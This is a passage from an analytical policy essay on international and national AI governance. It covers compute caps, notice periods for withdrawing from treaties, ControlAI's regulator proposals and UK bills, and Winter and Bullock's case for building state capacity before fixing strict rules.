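An AI agreement between close rivals would be more fragile. If one left and trained a much more powerful model, the other might fall behind militarily and economically, and the gap could widen if the new model helped to build the next. Compensation could not repair that. The departing state could also move quickly. After the naval treaty ended, Japan took until late 1941 to put into service the first battleship that far exceeded the treaty's limits. The chips needed to train AI would already exist, and Scher and colleagues concede that this would leave other states little time to stop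 a country that broke out of the agreement.

Fear that a rival will leave could be enough to end the agreement. Suppose that two rivals each get 10 if both keep the cap and −20 if both race. If one leaves without warning, it gets 0 and the other gets −50. A government would then do better to leave first if it thought the chance of a surprise departure by its rival was more than one in six. By contrast, if a trade agreement is worth 10, a partner's emergency tariff lowers that to 9, and abandoning the agreement brings 0, a government would stay even if it were certain of the tariff.

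A notice period removes the advantage of leaving first, because the rival can give notice the next day and become free at almost the same time. Leaving first then leads to a race worth −20, while waiting leads to a race only if the rival leaves. Each government should therefore stay, however suspicious it is, as long as there is some chance that the other will stay too. This works only if inspectors can detect a secret training run during the notice period. It also fails if a government is confident of winning the race and does not fear an accident.

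### Plans for national regulators

National plans for independent AI regulators give less attention to how governments could overrule them. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, would create three licences:

- Developers would need one to train models above 10²⁵ operations.
- Cloud companies and data centres would need one to operate above 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100 chips.
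- Companies that build applications on a licensed model would need one too, but approval would be automatic unless they made the model significantly more capable.

An AI Safety Board would set the thresholds and could order companies to shut down models. The plan does not mention an override, a review date or an expiry date, or specify who would appoint the board or whether anyone could dismiss its members. National versions of the plan differ on what independence means. In Britain, ControlAI would place the regulator under the government's science department, while in the United States it wants a permanent agency outside the Department of Commerce.

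Even without an override clause, a government could still override the board by amending the statute, appointing compliant members or cutting the board's budget. The board would probably clash with ministers early, because the plan also prohibits AI systems from improving other AI systems, and AI already writes much of the code for new models.

By contrast, the earlier British *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Act 2024* (2024), a bill that never became law, would have made its regulator easy to abolish. It would have created an AI Authority and let a minister change its functions or dissolve it, and the minister would only have had to consult people he or she considered appropriate. Abolishing the authority required no more than adjusting its duties did, and a minister who disliked one decision could have threatened to dissolve it.

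ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* (2026) drops the independent regulator and gives the main powers to the Home Secretary. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. The Home Secretary could order a developer to stop work for up to six months if a system's dangerous skills posed a material risk to national security. Renewing the order would require a fresh review and a statement of reasons to Parliament. The time limit resembles a sunset clause on emergency restrictions, but renewal would need no vote and could be repeated indefinitely.

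The bill also makes some kinds of loosening harder than tightening. The Home Secretary could put a supplier of computing power under monitoring by giving notice and reasons, but would need Parliament's approval to remove it from the register. The rules on how developers must avoid creating dangerous skills are less protected, because new regulations would take effect unless Parliament rejected them. A Home Secretary could therefore weaken these rules without winning a vote. The main safeguard is a duty to publish the threats and evidence behind the rules and to review that assessment at least every six months.

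### Building the capacity to act first

*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that governments should mostly avoid fixing strict rules now. Nobody knows which abilities the most important AI systems will have, and governments have a poor record of predicting technology. But recruiting experts and setting up secure ways to test models takes years, so a government that waits for clear evidence of danger will be unprepared to act on it. The paper therefore recommends that governments spend very heavily on preparation while placing few burdens on developers.

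Their measures include confidential reports from developers, independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, better security against theft and higher pay for government experts. They also favour rules that take effect only after a specified trigger, and would let an agency define which models the law covers, because a definition written into a statute can become outdated and takes a new bill to change. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version.

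Winter and Bullock recognise that flexible powers can weaken democratic control, and they want elected politicians to oversee the agencies that hold them. They decline to recommend broader emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a case in which the government appeared to misuse powers it might need in a real emergency. They think a treaty against frontier AI development is a bad idea and politically unrealistic in the near future.

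Winter and Bullock, like Finke, would build an expert institution before writing detailed conditions. Finke would cap training while the institution learns, but Winter and Bullock would let training continue. Which approach is better depends mainly on whether society could recover from harm that occurred during those years.

Preparation also does little about time inconsistency, because a government facing an election can ignore even a well-staffed agency's warning. Rules with a trigger address this best among Winter and Bullock's measures, because legislators would choose the response before they knew which company it would hurt. An adaptive speed limit would go further if an independent body adjusted it, because some cap would always be in force.

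### Whether an exit clause invites a race

One objection to all these treaty designs is that any provision for ending or leaving a treaty encourages a race. If developers know the end date, they can have their chips ready for it, and if governments can withdraw, each will watch the others for signs that they are about to do so. Scher and colleagues include barriers to withdrawal because they fear that if one country left to race, others would follow.

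The usual argument for withdrawal clauses is that states will not join an agreement they cannot leave. Finke adds that a government without enough freedom inside an agreement becomes more likely to violate it. A secret violation would be worse for the other members than an announced departure, which would give them time to respond. The usual argument does not hold for every agreement, since more than half of the security treaties that Koremenos and Nau sampled had no withdrawal clause. But those treaties did not restrict a technology that changes every few months, and a government may be more reluctant to bind itself permanently when it cannot predict what it would be giving up.

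The objection is strongest against a fixed end date, which can arrive when AI is no safer than before. It is weaker against a condition for relaxing the cap. If members raise the cap for everyone at once, none gains a head start, and a government that expects the cap to rise with better evidence has less reason to leave. A treaty with workable relaxation conditions should therefore face fewer withdrawals than one whose members can only keep the original cap or leave.

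Founders can also discourage leaving, but only up to a point. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a departing state must hand over or disable every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. It could still face sabotage or military strikes if it then tried to build superintelligence. Small states might comply. An American or Chinese government that had decided to race would be very unlikely to give up its data centres first. It could simply break the treaty, much as a government in Rosendorff and Milner's model leaves for good when the penalty for using the escape clause is too high. Scher and colleagues mention stronger methods, such as switches that would let each country permanently disable the other's chips, but leave them out of their draft. Without such switches, it would be more realistic to require a large state to keep to the cap and admit inspectors until its notice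 expired.
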